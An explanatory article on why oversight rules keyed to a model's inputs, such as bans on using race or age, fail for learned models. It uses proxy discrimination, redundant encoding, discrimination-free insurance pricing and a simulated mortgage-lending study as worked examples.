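# Why oversight rules keyed to a model's inputs break down for learned systems

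## Rules about what goes into a model and tests of what comes out

An input rule governs what people put into an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as the variables a lender feeds to a credit model, the prompts users send to a chatbot, or the data a developer uses to build a model. An output test checks the system's decisions, responses or actions, whatever went into it. For example, a ban on giving a credit model the applicant's race is an input rule. A regulator could carry out an output test by running the same model on sample borrowers and comparing the prices it gives to Black and white borrowers with similar finances.

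Input rules were developed for human officials and simple formulas. Most current AI systems instead learn from examples how to get from input to answer, without developers writing out the steps. The trained model computes intermediate quantities from its inputs, and these can carry the information that the rule's authors wanted to exclude. A company can therefore comply with an input rule while the harm the rule was meant to prevent continues.

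### Three families of input rule

The oldest kind of input rule is a list of forbidden variables. Under the US regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders "shall not take a prohibited basis into account" when they evaluate applicants. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, treat this provision as typical of the field. The prohibited bases include race, religion and, with exceptions, age. Lawyers call such traits protected characteristics. A lender with an automated system complies by deleting the columns that record these traits from its data.

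A company that runs a chatbot may place a separate program, called an input filter, between the user and the model. The filter reads each prompt and blocks any on a forbidden subject, such as a request for a nerve gas recipe, before it reaches the model.

A data-provenance requirement applies earlier still, while the developer is gathering training data. Data provenance is the record of where that data came from, who or what made it, and on what terms the developer may use it. A hospital might buy a diagnostic model only if the seller can show that every X-ray used to train it came from a named clinic with the patients' consent. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta, 2025) reports that AI regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, increasingly requires institutions to justify their training data. It proposes that regulators also set which categories of data are admissible and a range for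 how much weight each may carry.

Regulators outside AI have long made a similar distinction. *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) contrasts prescriptive standards, which would tell firms exactly how to design, train and use their algorithms, with performance standards, which specify outcomes to achieve or avoid and let firms choose the method. An input rule is prescriptive in this sense, and enforcing a performance standard requires an output test.

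### A scorecard and a trained model

A credit scorecard is a short table that turns facts about an applicant into points. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built one by hand from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. They removed age and number of dependents on ethical grounds, which left eight candidate variables, and sorted the values of each into bands. An applicant with no payments 30 to 59 days late in the past two years gets 8 points, one with a single such payment loses 14, and one with two or more loses 29. A monthly income of 3,000 or less subtracts 3 points, and an income above 10,000 adds 5. Every 20 points double the odds that the borrower will repay, so having one late payment rather than none, a difference of 22 points, cuts those odds by slightly more than half.

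Anyone who suspects such a scorecard of disadvantaging a group can check it line by line. It may still contain a proxy, which is a permitted input, or a combination of inputs, that stands in for a forbidden one, but the proxy and its points have to appear in the table. A bank can also use the table to explain a refusal, by pointing to the lines where the applicant lost the most points. Even these explanations are less settled for models that combine many decision trees. In a worked case in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), revolving credit became the leading reason for an applicant's low score when the applicant was compared with successful applicants who had more similar histories of late payment. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons.

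Lenders accept this loss of clarity because learned models often predict better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, models that pool many smaller ones, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC measures how well a predictor tells two groups apart, here defaulters and repayers. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect, and a point is 0.01. But the resulting model had hundreds of trees and no table of coefficients to give a regulator. Not every comparison shows this gain. Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built card scored 0.8502, and a second card, for which an algorithm chose the bands and variables, scored 0.8517, though their dataset was smaller than those the industry uses. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports a European Banking Authority figure that 54.12 percent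 of European banks were using AI to assess credit by November 2024.

Training itself has few steps. The developer collects past cases, each a set of inputs *x* with a known outcome *y* (did this borrower default?). The developer then picks a family of functions *h* with adjustable numbers in them, and a loss function that measures how far a prediction *h(x)* falls from the true *y*. An algorithm adjusts the numbers, usually in many small steps, to bring down the average loss over the *m* past cases:

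$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{loss}(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The fully specified function that comes out is the model.

A scorecard and a neural network differ in how much of *h* the data determine. Poretschkin and Naeven grade this in five levels. At the first, people write the whole function. At the second, which includes logistic regression, the usual formula behind a scorecard, people fix the form and the data set the coefficients. At the third, the data determine which variables are used, from a set people chose in advance. At the fourth, they determine the structure of the function, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree. At the fifth, which includes deep neural networks and large language models, the data also determine the features the model uses.

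In a neural network, the input numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple curve or cutoff to the sum. The next layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs. The numbers computed along the way for a given input are the model's internal activity. Nobody chooses what a particular unit measures. If a unit's value helps lower the loss, training tends to strengthen it.

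A learned feature is a quantity that a model computes internally from its inputs because training rewarded it, without anyone having specified it. Suppose a lender's network receives purchase records. A unit whose value rises with purchases of reading glasses and falls with purchases of college textbooks will roughly track age, even though no column records age and no engineer asked for it. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher (2026) makes the same point in legal terms, arguing that trained models sort people into categories of their own, which can closely match race or sex without naming either.

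A list of the variables a trained model relies on is a poor substitute for the scorecard's table. Gillis and Spiess fitted the same kind of model, a regression that selects its own variables, to ten samples from one simulated population of mortgage applicants. The selected variables differed considerably from sample to sample, but the predictions for each racial group looked similar across the three models they plotted. An inspector judging the models by their variable lists would have reached different verdicts on models that treated the groups nearly the same way.

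### Why regulators favor input rules

Input rules still have advantages. An inspector can check compliance before anyone uses the system, because the list of columns or the license for the data already exists by then. The check takes little work and requires no access to the model's workings, which companies guard and which few people could understand in a learned model anyway.

Automation strengthens one part of the case for input rules. A mortgage broker who meets an applicant in person sees the applicant's race, and nobody can prove afterward that it didn't affect the price of the loan. Gillis and Spiess point out that a lender using an algorithm can guarantee that a given variable was not an input.

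Rules based on how much computation a developer uses for training have the same attractions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that measure because developers can calculate it before deployment and outsiders can verify it without seeing proprietary details. But in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a threshold identifies the models that must then undergo reporting and evaluation, whereas regulators often look no further once they have checked a model against a list of forbidden variables.

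Regulators can also test a model's outputs before it is used. Gillis and Spiess propose doing this by applying a lender's pricing rule to a hypothetical population, much as bank supervisors run stress tests. The regulator would then need the pricing rule itself, a suitable population and a standard for comparing groups, none of which it needs if it only checks which input variables the lender uses.

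### False assurance

False assurance occurs when an organization complies with an input rule, the harm the rule targets is still present, and someone (a regulator, a court, a customer or the organization itself) takes the compliance as evidence that the harm is absent.

False assurance occurs when the listed item is missing from the input, but the harm that legislators meant to prevent still happens. This differs from breaking the rule and from having an incomplete rule. A lender that leaves the sex column in its data has broken a ban on using sex, and an inspector who looks at the columns will find it. If a list names race and sex but omits age, it doesn't cover harm to older applicants, and legislators can add age to the list.

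When the stand-ins are few and obvious, the list is merely incomplete, and adding the missing ones, such as zip codes, can fix it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that this fails for learned models, because a model without the intuitive proxies comes to rely on less intuitive ones. The stand-in may also be a combination of many variables, each innocuous alone, which leaves no obvious item to add to the list.

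An institution can give false assurance without acting in bad faith. In the mid-twentieth century, American banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods while claiming that race had nothing to do with it. Prince and Schwarcz class this practice, known as redlining, as deliberate. A lender using a learned model can produce a similar result without intending to, and can sincerely believe that race played no part.

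After a complaint that a man had received a credit line twenty times higher than his wife's, Goldman Sachs answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender." *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) uses this reply to illustrate the mistake its title names, which is to keep judging a decision by its inputs when a learned model makes it. The complaint does not prove discrimination, but the bank offered the absence of a gender column as proof that it could not have discriminated.

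### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on input rules alone runs as follows.

1. An input rule certifies only that a listed item is absent from the input.
2. The harm depends on what the model computes and does.
3. A learned model can often rebuild the listed item, or its equivalent, from permitted inputs.
4. Training rewards it for doing so whenever that helps the task.

Hence obedience alone is weak evidence that the harm is absent.

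The claim about certification is nearly true by definition. It also covers provenance rules if the listed item is data that is unlicensed or has no recorded origin.

The claim about harm is more open to dispute. Some people hold that a lender who ignores race acts fairly, whatever prices result, and that lenders should only have to follow the rule against using it. Gillis acknowledges this view but replies that, even by that standard, deleting the race column is unlikely to keep race from playing a part. Prince and Schwarcz add that some laws, such as those on genetic information and preexisting conditions, exist mainly to prevent certain results. A person with a troubling genetic test should not find it harder to get a job, and how an employer's model reached the rejection is secondary.

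To show how a model could reconstruct a missing input, Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model aims only to minimize future claims. The model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family connection to those cancers. If the insurer could hold genetic risk constant, membership would probably no longer predict claims, so it is a proxy for genes. If the insurer held race constant instead, membership would predict claims as well as before, so it is not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on Black applicants. Gillis gives a simpler example of a lender that excludes age but trains its algorithm on applicants' Amazon purchases. Age helps predict default and purchases reveal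 age, so the algorithm recovers it. Both cases are thought experiments, so they show how a model could reconstruct a missing input but not how often this happens.

The claim about reward follows from the loss function, which measures only prediction error. Deleting a column changes the input *x* but not the loss function, so the model still benefits from any internal quantity that replaces the deleted column. The condition "whenever that helps the task" does limit the claim, however. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when a forbidden trait predicts the outcome in ways that permitted data cannot capture more directly. They consider the risk lowest when the trait is predictive only because it correlates with something measurable, such as college graduation. A model that already has graduation records gains little by reconstructing the trait.

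Obeying a rule about inputs is weak evidence that a model is harmless if harmful models obey almost as often as harmless ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40 of 100 lenders run models that charge older borrowers more because of their age, and that a regulator bans age as an input. If the models are scorecards, nearly all of that harm requires a line for age in the table, so perhaps 4 of the 40 obey the ban, along with 57 of the 60 harmless lenders. A regulator who learns that a lender obeys can then lower the estimated chance of harm from 40 percent to about 7 percent (4 in 61). If the models can reconstruct age from purchase records, perhaps 36 of the 40 obey, along with the same 57, and the estimate falls only to about 39 percent (36 in 93).

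## How a model can use information it was never given

Elementary probability shows when a learned model can rebuild forbidden information from permitted inputs, when training rewards it for doing so, and how large the effect is.

### The guess inside a blind model

Suppose a lender predicts an outcome *Y*, such as default, from permitted inputs *X*, after deleting a protected characteristic *D* that divides applicants into groups. If training penalizes squared errors, the most accurate model gives each applicant the average outcome of people with the same inputs, which statisticians write as E[Y|X]. Those people belong to different groups, so their average is a weighted average of the groups' averages:

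$$E[Y\mid X]=\sum_{d} E[Y\mid X, D=d]\cdot P(D=d\mid X)$$

E[Y|X, D=d] is the risk of people in group *d* who have these inputs. P(D=d|X) is the probability that someone with these inputs belongs to group *d*, so it is in effect a guess at the deleted characteristic. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) call E[Y|X] the "unawareness price" and trace indirect discrimination to P(D=d|X). According to *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), their paper gave the first mathematical definition of direct and indirect discrimination.

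In a simple example, two groups are the same size, and 10 percent of people in group A and 20 percent in group B default, whatever their other inputs. An applicant whose inputs make membership of B 80 percent likely gets a score of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. One whose inputs make membership of B only 10 percent likely gets 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. Because the inputs predict default only by indicating the group, the whole seven-point difference comes from the estimate of group membership. Two members of group A, each with a true risk of 10 percent, could receive these scores because one of them resembles members of group B.

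The formula proves that if people with the same inputs but from different groups differ in risk, an accurate blind model's scores will, other things equal, rise with the probability of belonging to the riskier group. Lindholm and colleagues stress that the inference about group membership is implicit and that the insurer need not hold any data on *D*. The formula holds for any way of dividing people, including by star sign, and it describes a model's scores, not how the model computes them. It therefore does not prove that any unit inside the model tracks the group.

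### Taking the guess out

Lindholm and colleagues propose replacing P(D=d|X) with a weight that is the same for every applicant. The simplest choice is each group's share of the population:

$$h(X)=\sum_{d} E[Y\mid X, D=d]\cdot P(D=d)$$

This is called the discrimination-free price. In the example, each group has a weight of one half, so every applicant gets a score of 15 percent.

One illustration uses invented health insurance data in which women claim more often than men and smoke more. Women make up 45 percent of the portfolio but 85 percent of the smokers. An insurer that drops gender and averages over everyone in each smoking category gets a claim frequency of 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. If the insurer instead applies the portfolio's overall mix of men and women to both categories, the figures become 0.200 and 0.184. About 70 percent of the apparent penalty for smoking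 therefore came from smokers being more likely to be women. This happens in a two-row table, without any machine learning. If the group with more claims smoked less, a price that ignored gender would instead understate the effect of smoking.

The correction leaves an input's own effect in place. Diabetes raises health costs and is more common in some ethnic groups, so Lindholm and colleagues would keep it in the model and remove only the part of its weight that comes from its correlation with ethnicity. An applicant's native language would lose most of its weight, because they expect it to have little direct effect on claims.

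In the smoking example, the discrimination-free prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 in claims, so the insurer has to adjust either the prices or the weights. Counting women as 48.3 percent of the portfolio, instead of their actual 44.8 percent, closes the gap. Prices that ignore a real difference in risk also make one group subsidize another, and overcharged customers may leave.

The more serious difficulty for input rules is that the insurer needs data on *D* to estimate each group's risk. It must know which groups its past customers belonged to, though not the group of a new applicant. A rule that forbids collecting data on the characteristic therefore also prevents the repair.

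Prince and Schwarcz describe an earlier version of the method, by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The analyst fits the model with the forbidden characteristic included, then assigns every person the population average of that characteristic when computing scores. Prince and Schwarcz warn that a firm may be tempted to discriminate on purpose once it learns how well the characteristic predicts claims. They also doubt whether the procedure is legal, since it explicitly takes group membership into account.

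The insurer may not need to know every policyholder's group. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that receives only the permitted inputs and produces a separate price for each possible group. Training it requires the true group for only some policyholders. On synthetic data with many group labels missing, it greatly outperformed a conventional network trained only on the complete records.

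### Two inputs that reveal nothing separately

A regulator might try to stop the guessing by checking each permitted input and removing any that correlates with the group. That check fails on the following population, which has the same two groups as before. There are two yes/no inputs, and each of the four combinations of answers accounts for a quarter of the applicants.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Group | Risk of default |
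|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | A | 10% |
| no | yes | B | 20% |
| yes | no | B | 20% |
| yes | yes | A | 10% |

Among applicants who answer yes on input 1, half are in group A and half are in group B, and the same is true of those who answer no. Input 2 follows the same pattern, so each input on its own has zero correlation with the group. But an applicant belongs to B exactly when the two answers differ, so anyone who knows both inputs knows the group.

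An additive scorecard starts from a base score and adds a fixed amount for each yes. Average risk is 15 percent whether input 1 is yes or no, and the same is true of input 2, so the best-fitting scorecard gives both inputs zero points and scores everyone at 15 percent. No other choice of points would match the risk in every group. To score applicants with no yes at 10 percent and those with one at 20 percent, the scorecard would have to add 10 percentage points for each yes, and applicants with two would then score 30 percent instead of 10.

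A two-level decision tree splits applicants on input 1 and then, within each branch, on input 2. It has one endpoint for each row of the table, so it recovers 10 and 20 percent exactly.

A small neural network can do the same. Count yes as 1 and no as 0. One unit subtracts input 2 from input 1, another subtracts input 1 from input 2, and both turn negative results into zero. The sum of their outputs is 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match. The network then adds 10 percentage points to a base of 10 percent whenever the sum is 1. That sum is a learned feature identical to membership of group B, although nobody supplied the group and neither input alone indicates it.

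In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) use the term "redundant encoding" for replacing an explicit check of group membership with a test that is equivalent in practice. They present it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring characteristics such as race or sex. They worried mainly about advertising based on months or years of online activity, in which group membership may be "embedded holographically". They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide a man's homosexuality, and they cite an informal study that predicted it from the preferences of his male friends. The user, the advertising network and the advertiser may all be unaware of the encoding.

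The two-input population is artificial, but the same effect occurs in richer data. In Gillis's simulation of mortgage lending, racial gaps in predicted risk persisted even without the ten inputs most correlated with race. Images are a more extreme case, since a single pixel reveals almost nothing about a person.

### Three definitions of a proxy

A rule that bans proxies as well as protected characteristics has to define "proxy". The simplest definition is an input that correlates highly with the protected characteristic. By that definition, neither of the two inputs is a proxy, so the rule allows a tree that uses them to separate the groups perfectly.

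Gillis discusses a model bill by Mikella Hurley and Julius Adebayo that extends this definition to combinations of data points. The extension covers the pair, but an inspector would still have to find that pair, and 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A ban on correlated inputs is also too broad. Gillis notes that most inputs lenders use to price credit, even in traditional lending, correlate with a protected characteristic.

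Under the definition behind Prince and Schwarcz's Facebook-group example, an input is a proxy if it loses predictive value once the analyst holds the protected characteristic constant. In the two-input example, neither input predicts default alone, so testing each input separately again finds no proxy. Whether the two answers differ does predict default, and this combination is a proxy because risk within each group is the same whatever the inputs.

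That last fact is an assumption of the example, and an analyst with only the data could not confirm it. Every member of group A has matching answers and every member of group B has differing ones, so the analyst cannot compare people in the same group whose answers differ from those whose answers match. The data would look the same if differing answers caused default directly and the group were irrelevant. Real encodings usually have exceptions that an analyst can study, but the two explanations remain hard to separate. Even zip codes, the standard example of a proxy for race, are likely to contain information about default, Gillis argues, and in most cases nobody can isolate the part of a variable that merely stands in for a protected characteristic.

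Discrimination-free pricing has the same problem. It requires an estimate of the risk for group A applicants with differing answers, and there are no such applicants. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that records whether customers attended a girls' college or a boys' college. The insurer could drop that input or assume that gender has the same effect at every college, but it has no data to check that assumption. The correction is therefore least reliable when the permitted inputs completely reveal the group.

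Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model. They split the program that computes a score into an intermediate computation and the remaining steps. A model uses a proxy, on their definition, if the result of some intermediate computation is strongly associated with the protected characteristic and also influences the output. For an intermediate result *C* and a characteristic *D*, they measure association as

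$$1-\frac{H(C\mid D)+H(D\mid C)}{H(C,D)}$$

Here H(C|D) is the uncertainty that remains about *C* once *D* is known, H(D|C) is the reverse, and H(C,D) is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure is 1 if each perfectly predicts the other and 0 if they are independent. Influence is the probability that the output changes when the analyst replaces one person's intermediate result with that of another randomly chosen person.

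In the small neural network, the sum of the two units has an association of 1 with the group. Replacing that sum with another applicant's changes the score half the time, so its influence is 0.5. In the decision tree, the relevant computation is the final score itself, which is 20 percent exactly when the applicant belongs to B. The scorecard gives everyone the same score, so nothing in it has any influence. An inspector who looks only at inputs has to treat the tree and the scorecard alike, but under Datta and colleagues' definition, the tree uses a proxy and the scorecard does not.

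They require association in both directions because enough inputs together will predict almost any protected characteristic. Most learned models would therefore violate a one-way standard, including those that make no use of the connection. Prediction in the other direction usually fails, since knowing someone's race does not reveal their whole file.

Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based purely on the relation between inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once:

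- If the characteristic is itself an input and affects the output, the model uses it.
- The verdict stays the same when a perfect prediction from the other inputs replaces an input.
- The verdict stays the same when someone adds an input that has no effect.
- If the inputs are independent of the characteristic, the model does not use it.

The requirements conflict because the proxy's effect can cancel out in the overall function after a replacement of the second kind. Datta and colleagues therefore examine the program's individual steps. In one of their examples, a bank uses zip codes to favor white applicants, then hides the pattern by also making offers to people who show little interest in a loan and would probably decline. The offers are then not associated with race, but a step in the program still sorts applicants by race.

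This method demands more than checking a list of variables, because the inspector needs the model's program and a sample of people whose protected characteristic is known. The search can also miss a proxy made up of many different computations that each have little influence. Someone must still judge whether a particular use of a proxy is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity.

### Three conditions for recovery

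For two groups, subtracting the discrimination-free price from the blind price leaves a product:

$$E[Y\mid X]-h(X)=\big(E[Y\mid X,B]-E[Y\mid X,A]\big)\cdot\big(P(B\mid X)-P(B)\big)$$

The first bracket is the difference in risk between members of B and members of A who have the same inputs. The second is the difference between the guessed probability that the applicant is in B and B's share of the population. For the applicant who is 80 percent likely to be in B, the product is 10 percentage points times 0.3, or 3 points, which is the increase from 15 to 18 percent. If either bracket is zero, the blind price is already discrimination-free.

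The formula describes the most accurate possible model, which a real model may be unable to approximate. A real model can recover information about the group only if the inputs together contain that information, the information helps with the task, and the model is flexible enough to extract it.

If the inputs together carry no information about the group, the guess for every applicant equals the group's share of the population. Checking each input separately is not enough, because in the two-input example neither input carries any information about the group on its own. A lender with a short list of inputs is more likely to meet the condition than one with years of purchase records, though in the smoking example a single input violated it.

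If the withheld information does not improve predictions, training does not reward the model for recovering it. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) construct a case with two permitted inputs, one of which has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected characteristic. The expected claim depends only on the other input, so an insurer that knew the characteristic would charge the same prices as one that did not. Average prices can still differ between groups because the input that affects the expected claim has a correlation of 0.1 with the characteristic. The prices also fail three common tests of group fairness.

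Removing a legitimate input from a model can make a forbidden one useful. Prince and Schwarcz cite research on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on initial applications. Employers who cannot see the records may assume that Black applicants are more likely to have a criminal record, and so hire fewer of them. The research concerns human employers, but a model without the records could gain accuracy by inferring race in the same way. Giving the model more relevant data can remove that gain, but it also reduces applicants' privacy, and Prince and Schwarcz caution that the extra data may instead make race easier to target.

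A model that is too rigid cannot extract the information even when the inputs contain it, as the additive scorecard shows. But rigidity protects only against encodings that the model cannot represent. A scorecard with a line for native language could pick up ethnicity from that line alone. A rigid model also loses some accuracy because it cannot use legitimate combinations of inputs.

The training procedure and the amount of data also matter. Some algorithms grow a tree one split at a time and stop when the next split brings no immediate gain. These would never start on the two-input example, because splitting on either input alone does not separate the groups at all. If group B consisted of everyone with an odd number of yes answers to 20 questions, a tree would need more than a million endpoints to identify its members, and few lenders have enough past cases to fill that many endpoints.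 Most encodings in real data are probably much easier to learn. A purchase of reading glasses is a clue to age on its own, and even a simple model can add up many such clues.

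## Lists of forbidden and permitted variables

Legislators who want to keep race or age out of automated lending can ban the characteristic itself, ban its proxies as well, or allow only variables approved in advance. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis examines all three kinds of list using a simulated mortgage lender and concludes that each fails even by its own standard. There is strong evidence that ordinary loan data reveal protected characteristics, but weaker evidence that lending models use that information.

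### A simulated mortgage lender

The simulation starts from about 3,000 mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act required lenders to disclose basic facts about each application, and a follow-up survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added details of the applicants' finances, jobs and properties. The dataset is old but unusually rich, and it records each applicant's race, gender, age and marital status, which a researcher needs in order to see how a model treats each group.

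The data show which applications lenders approved, but not which borrowers later defaulted, so Gillis had to simulate the defaults. Gillis first fit a regression that predicts approval from about 50 characteristics of the loan and the borrower, leaving out race and ethnicity. Gillis then treated a low chance of approval as a high risk of default, scaled the risks so that the default rate among approved applicants matched a published figure, and used each applicant's risk to draw at random whether they defaulted.

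The simulated lender trains a model on 2,000 of these applicants, with more than 40 variables for each, and applies it to another 2,000. The model is usually a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicted a lower median risk for white applicants than for minority applicants, even without race among its inputs.

Simulated defaults limit what this can prove. *Big Data and Discrimination*, which introduced the simulation, warns readers not to treat its figures as real-world observations. If loan officers in 1990 turned down Black applicants more often than their finances justified, the regression would have attributed some of those refusals to characteristics common among Black applicants, and the simulated defaults would carry the same bias. But Gillis's tests of whether loan data reveal age, marital status or race use only what the dataset records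 about real applicants.

### Banning the characteristic

A ban on using a protected characteristic such as race is meant to stop lenders from considering it directly. Complying helps a lender answer a charge of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of such a characteristic. The lender can comply easily by deleting the column, after which any two applicants who differ only in race get the same score.

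A common statistical audit checks whether race still affects lending decisions after accounting for every legitimate fact about each applicant. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) points out that an auditor who did this for a model without race, using all of the model's risk variables, would correctly find that race had no effect. That result may make such a lender seem fair, but it follows from deleting the race column, and the auditor would get it whether or not the model had reconstructed race from other variables.

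Gillis removed age from the Boston data and tested how well the other variables could predict it. The dataset records only whether an applicant is above or below the median age for the area. The AUC was 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Gillis considers these scores a lower bound, because the dataset consists mainly of conventional loan variables and many lenders now have richer data.

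The scores show that the data contain these characteristics, but not that a model predicting default would use them. Gillis thinks a model is most likely to use characteristics that bear directly on repayment. Age may be one, since an older borrower is less likely to live long enough to repay. Marital status may be another, because it could affect whether people default when they owe more than their home is worth. As the data get richer, a model without the column for such a characteristic makes predictions closer to those of a model that has it, until the ban makes no difference.

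Deleting the race column can also widen the gap between groups. Gillis gives the example of a lender that knows only whether applicants attended college. Ability is equally common among white and minority applicants, and people with more ability default less. The lender cannot observe ability, but college attendance is a clue to it. Because colleges discriminate against minority applicants, not having attended is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority applicant than for a white one.

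The effect appears in a hypothetical pool of 100 white and 100 minority applicants. In each group, 50 people have high ability and a 5 percent risk of default, and 50 have low ability and a 15 percent risk, so both groups average 10 percent. All the high-ability white applicants attended college, but only half of the high-ability minority applicants did. No low-ability applicants in either group attended.

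| | White applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Attended college | 50 people, 5% risk | 25 people, 5% risk |
| Did not attend | 50 people, 15% risk | 75 people, 11.7% risk |

A lender that ignores race assigns all 125 people who did not attend college their average risk, 13 percent. The average predicted risk is then 9 percent for white applicants and 11 percent for minority applicants. A lender that uses race assigns 15 percent to white applicants without college and 11.7 percent to minority applicants without college, and the overall average for each racial group is 10 percent. Banning the use of race therefore creates a gap of two percentage points in predicted risk between groups that are equally likely to default. In Gillis's simulated version, adding race to the model brought the two groups' predicted risks closer together.

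The discrimination-free price that Lindholm and colleagues propose would not close the gap, because it gives everyone with the same inputs the same score, here 13.3 percent for anyone who did not attend college.

A similar distortion can occur when most of the training data come from one group. If the number of children predicts default only for white applicants, a model that excludes race still gives that number the same weight for everyone. Gillis notes that Black applicants accounted for less than 10 percent of the mortgage applications reported in 2000, so patterns that hold for white applicants will tend to dominate.

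Gillis argues that including race can narrow the gap, though it is unlikely to do so when race is itself directly related to default. Nobody can reliably predict whether including it will narrow or widen the gap.

These two objections to the ban partly offset each other. If a lender's other data reveal race, a sufficiently flexible model can learn that the lack of a college education means less for minority applicants, and the gap shrinks even though race is still excluded from the inputs. In the college example, minority applicants do worst when the ban hides race completely.

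### Banning proxies

Some lenders already go further and leave out well-known proxies such as zip codes. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have let lenders accused of using a model with a discriminatory effect defend themselves by showing that none of the model's factors relied in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected characteristics. The department left this defense out of its final rule in 2020.

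A ban on proxies is meant to stop a model from using race indirectly. To enforce it, regulators have to define a proxy, and every definition in the previous section either misses some proxies or is hard to apply. The easiest definition to apply is high correlation with the protected characteristic. Gillis tested it by removing race and the ten variables most correlated with race. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close.

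Some of the narrowing had little to do with race. A model with fewer variables has less information to tell borrowers apart, so all its predictions move closer to the average. Gillis does not report what happens when the lender removes ten other variables, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from choosing the ten most correlated with race.

Gillis attributes the remaining gap to combinations of variables, but the simulation cannot show that the model used them to infer race. The simulated defaults come from a formula that omits race, so two applicants who share all of the roughly 50 characteristics in the formula have the same risk, whatever their race. An ideal model with all those characteristics would not predict default any better by inferring race. Its predictions would still differ between groups if the groups differed in debt, credit history or other characteristics that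 the formula links to default.

A model trained on 2,000 applicants is not ideal, and one of Gillis's regressions did give race some weight when it was available, predicting lower risk for white borrowers. This was presumably because race was a convenient summary of other variables. Guessing race could also become more useful to a model once the lender removes ten variables, since race may carry some of the missing information. But the simulation does not separate this effect from the ordinary influence of the remaining variables, so it is better evidence that banning the most obvious proxies leaves a gap than that hidden use of race causes the gap.

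Lawmakers who rely on intuition may also ban the wrong variables. Gillis compared how well two sources of information predict whether a borrower is Black: the census equivalent of zip codes for the Boston area, and the mostly conventional loan variables in the mortgage data. Gillis found that the loan variables did better at almost every cutoff, identifying more of the Black borrowers for a given rate of false alarms.

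The same passage reports an AUC of 0.86 for the zip-code areas and 0.79 for the loan variables, which contradicts the claim that loan variables reveal more about race than zip codes do. AUC is the area under the curve that plots correct identifications against false alarms, so the loan variables' curve, which is higher almost everywhere, should also have the larger area. The article probably has the two numbers swapped. Gillis's December 2021 version contains the same contradiction. If the printed numbers are correct, the claim is wrong, but the loan variables still predict race with an AUC of 0.79, so a lender that deletes zip codes keeps much of the information the deletion was meant to remove.

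### Better predictions or recovered race

A learned model can widen the gap between groups without inferring anyone's race. Gillis compared a random forest that used every variable except race with a simple regression on four variables: housing costs relative to income, total debt payments relative to income, the length of the loan, and whether its interest rate was fixed. The forest's predictions were more spread out, and when groups differ in characteristics that predict default, a wider spread can mean a larger gap. But the two models differed in both type and number of variables, and the comparison does not show whether the forest was inferring race.

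Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, distinguish two ways a better model can affect groups differently. Its greater flexibility lets it fit the true relation between the permitted inputs and default more closely. It may also combine those inputs to infer an excluded characteristic, which they call triangulation.

Flexibility alone can change a racial group's average predicted risk. Suppose the risk of default is 4 percent for people with light debts, 5 percent for those with moderate debts and 12 percent for those with heavy debts. These risks are the same for every race, and a third of all applicants fall into each category. A model restricted to a straight line does best by predicting 3, 7 and 11 percent. A flexible model predicts the true risks, which are higher than the straight-line predictions for people with light or heavy debts and lower for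 those with moderate debts. A racial group with many heavily indebted members and few moderately indebted ones therefore gets a higher average predicted risk from the flexible model, even though knowing race would add nothing to that model's predictions.

Fuster and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. Their evidence is more relevant to real lending than the Boston simulation because it includes repayment records, which the Boston data lack. Gillis took the simulation's overall default rate from an earlier version of their paper. In a VoxEU summary of their results, Fuster and colleagues report that machine learning affects groups unequally, mainly because it is more flexible rather than because it triangulates race.

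Machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, but it increased the disparity in interest rates among those who got them. By Gillis's account of the paper, the gap in approvals narrowed slightly, while rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers rose. A regulator who looked only at approvals would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who looked only at interest rates.

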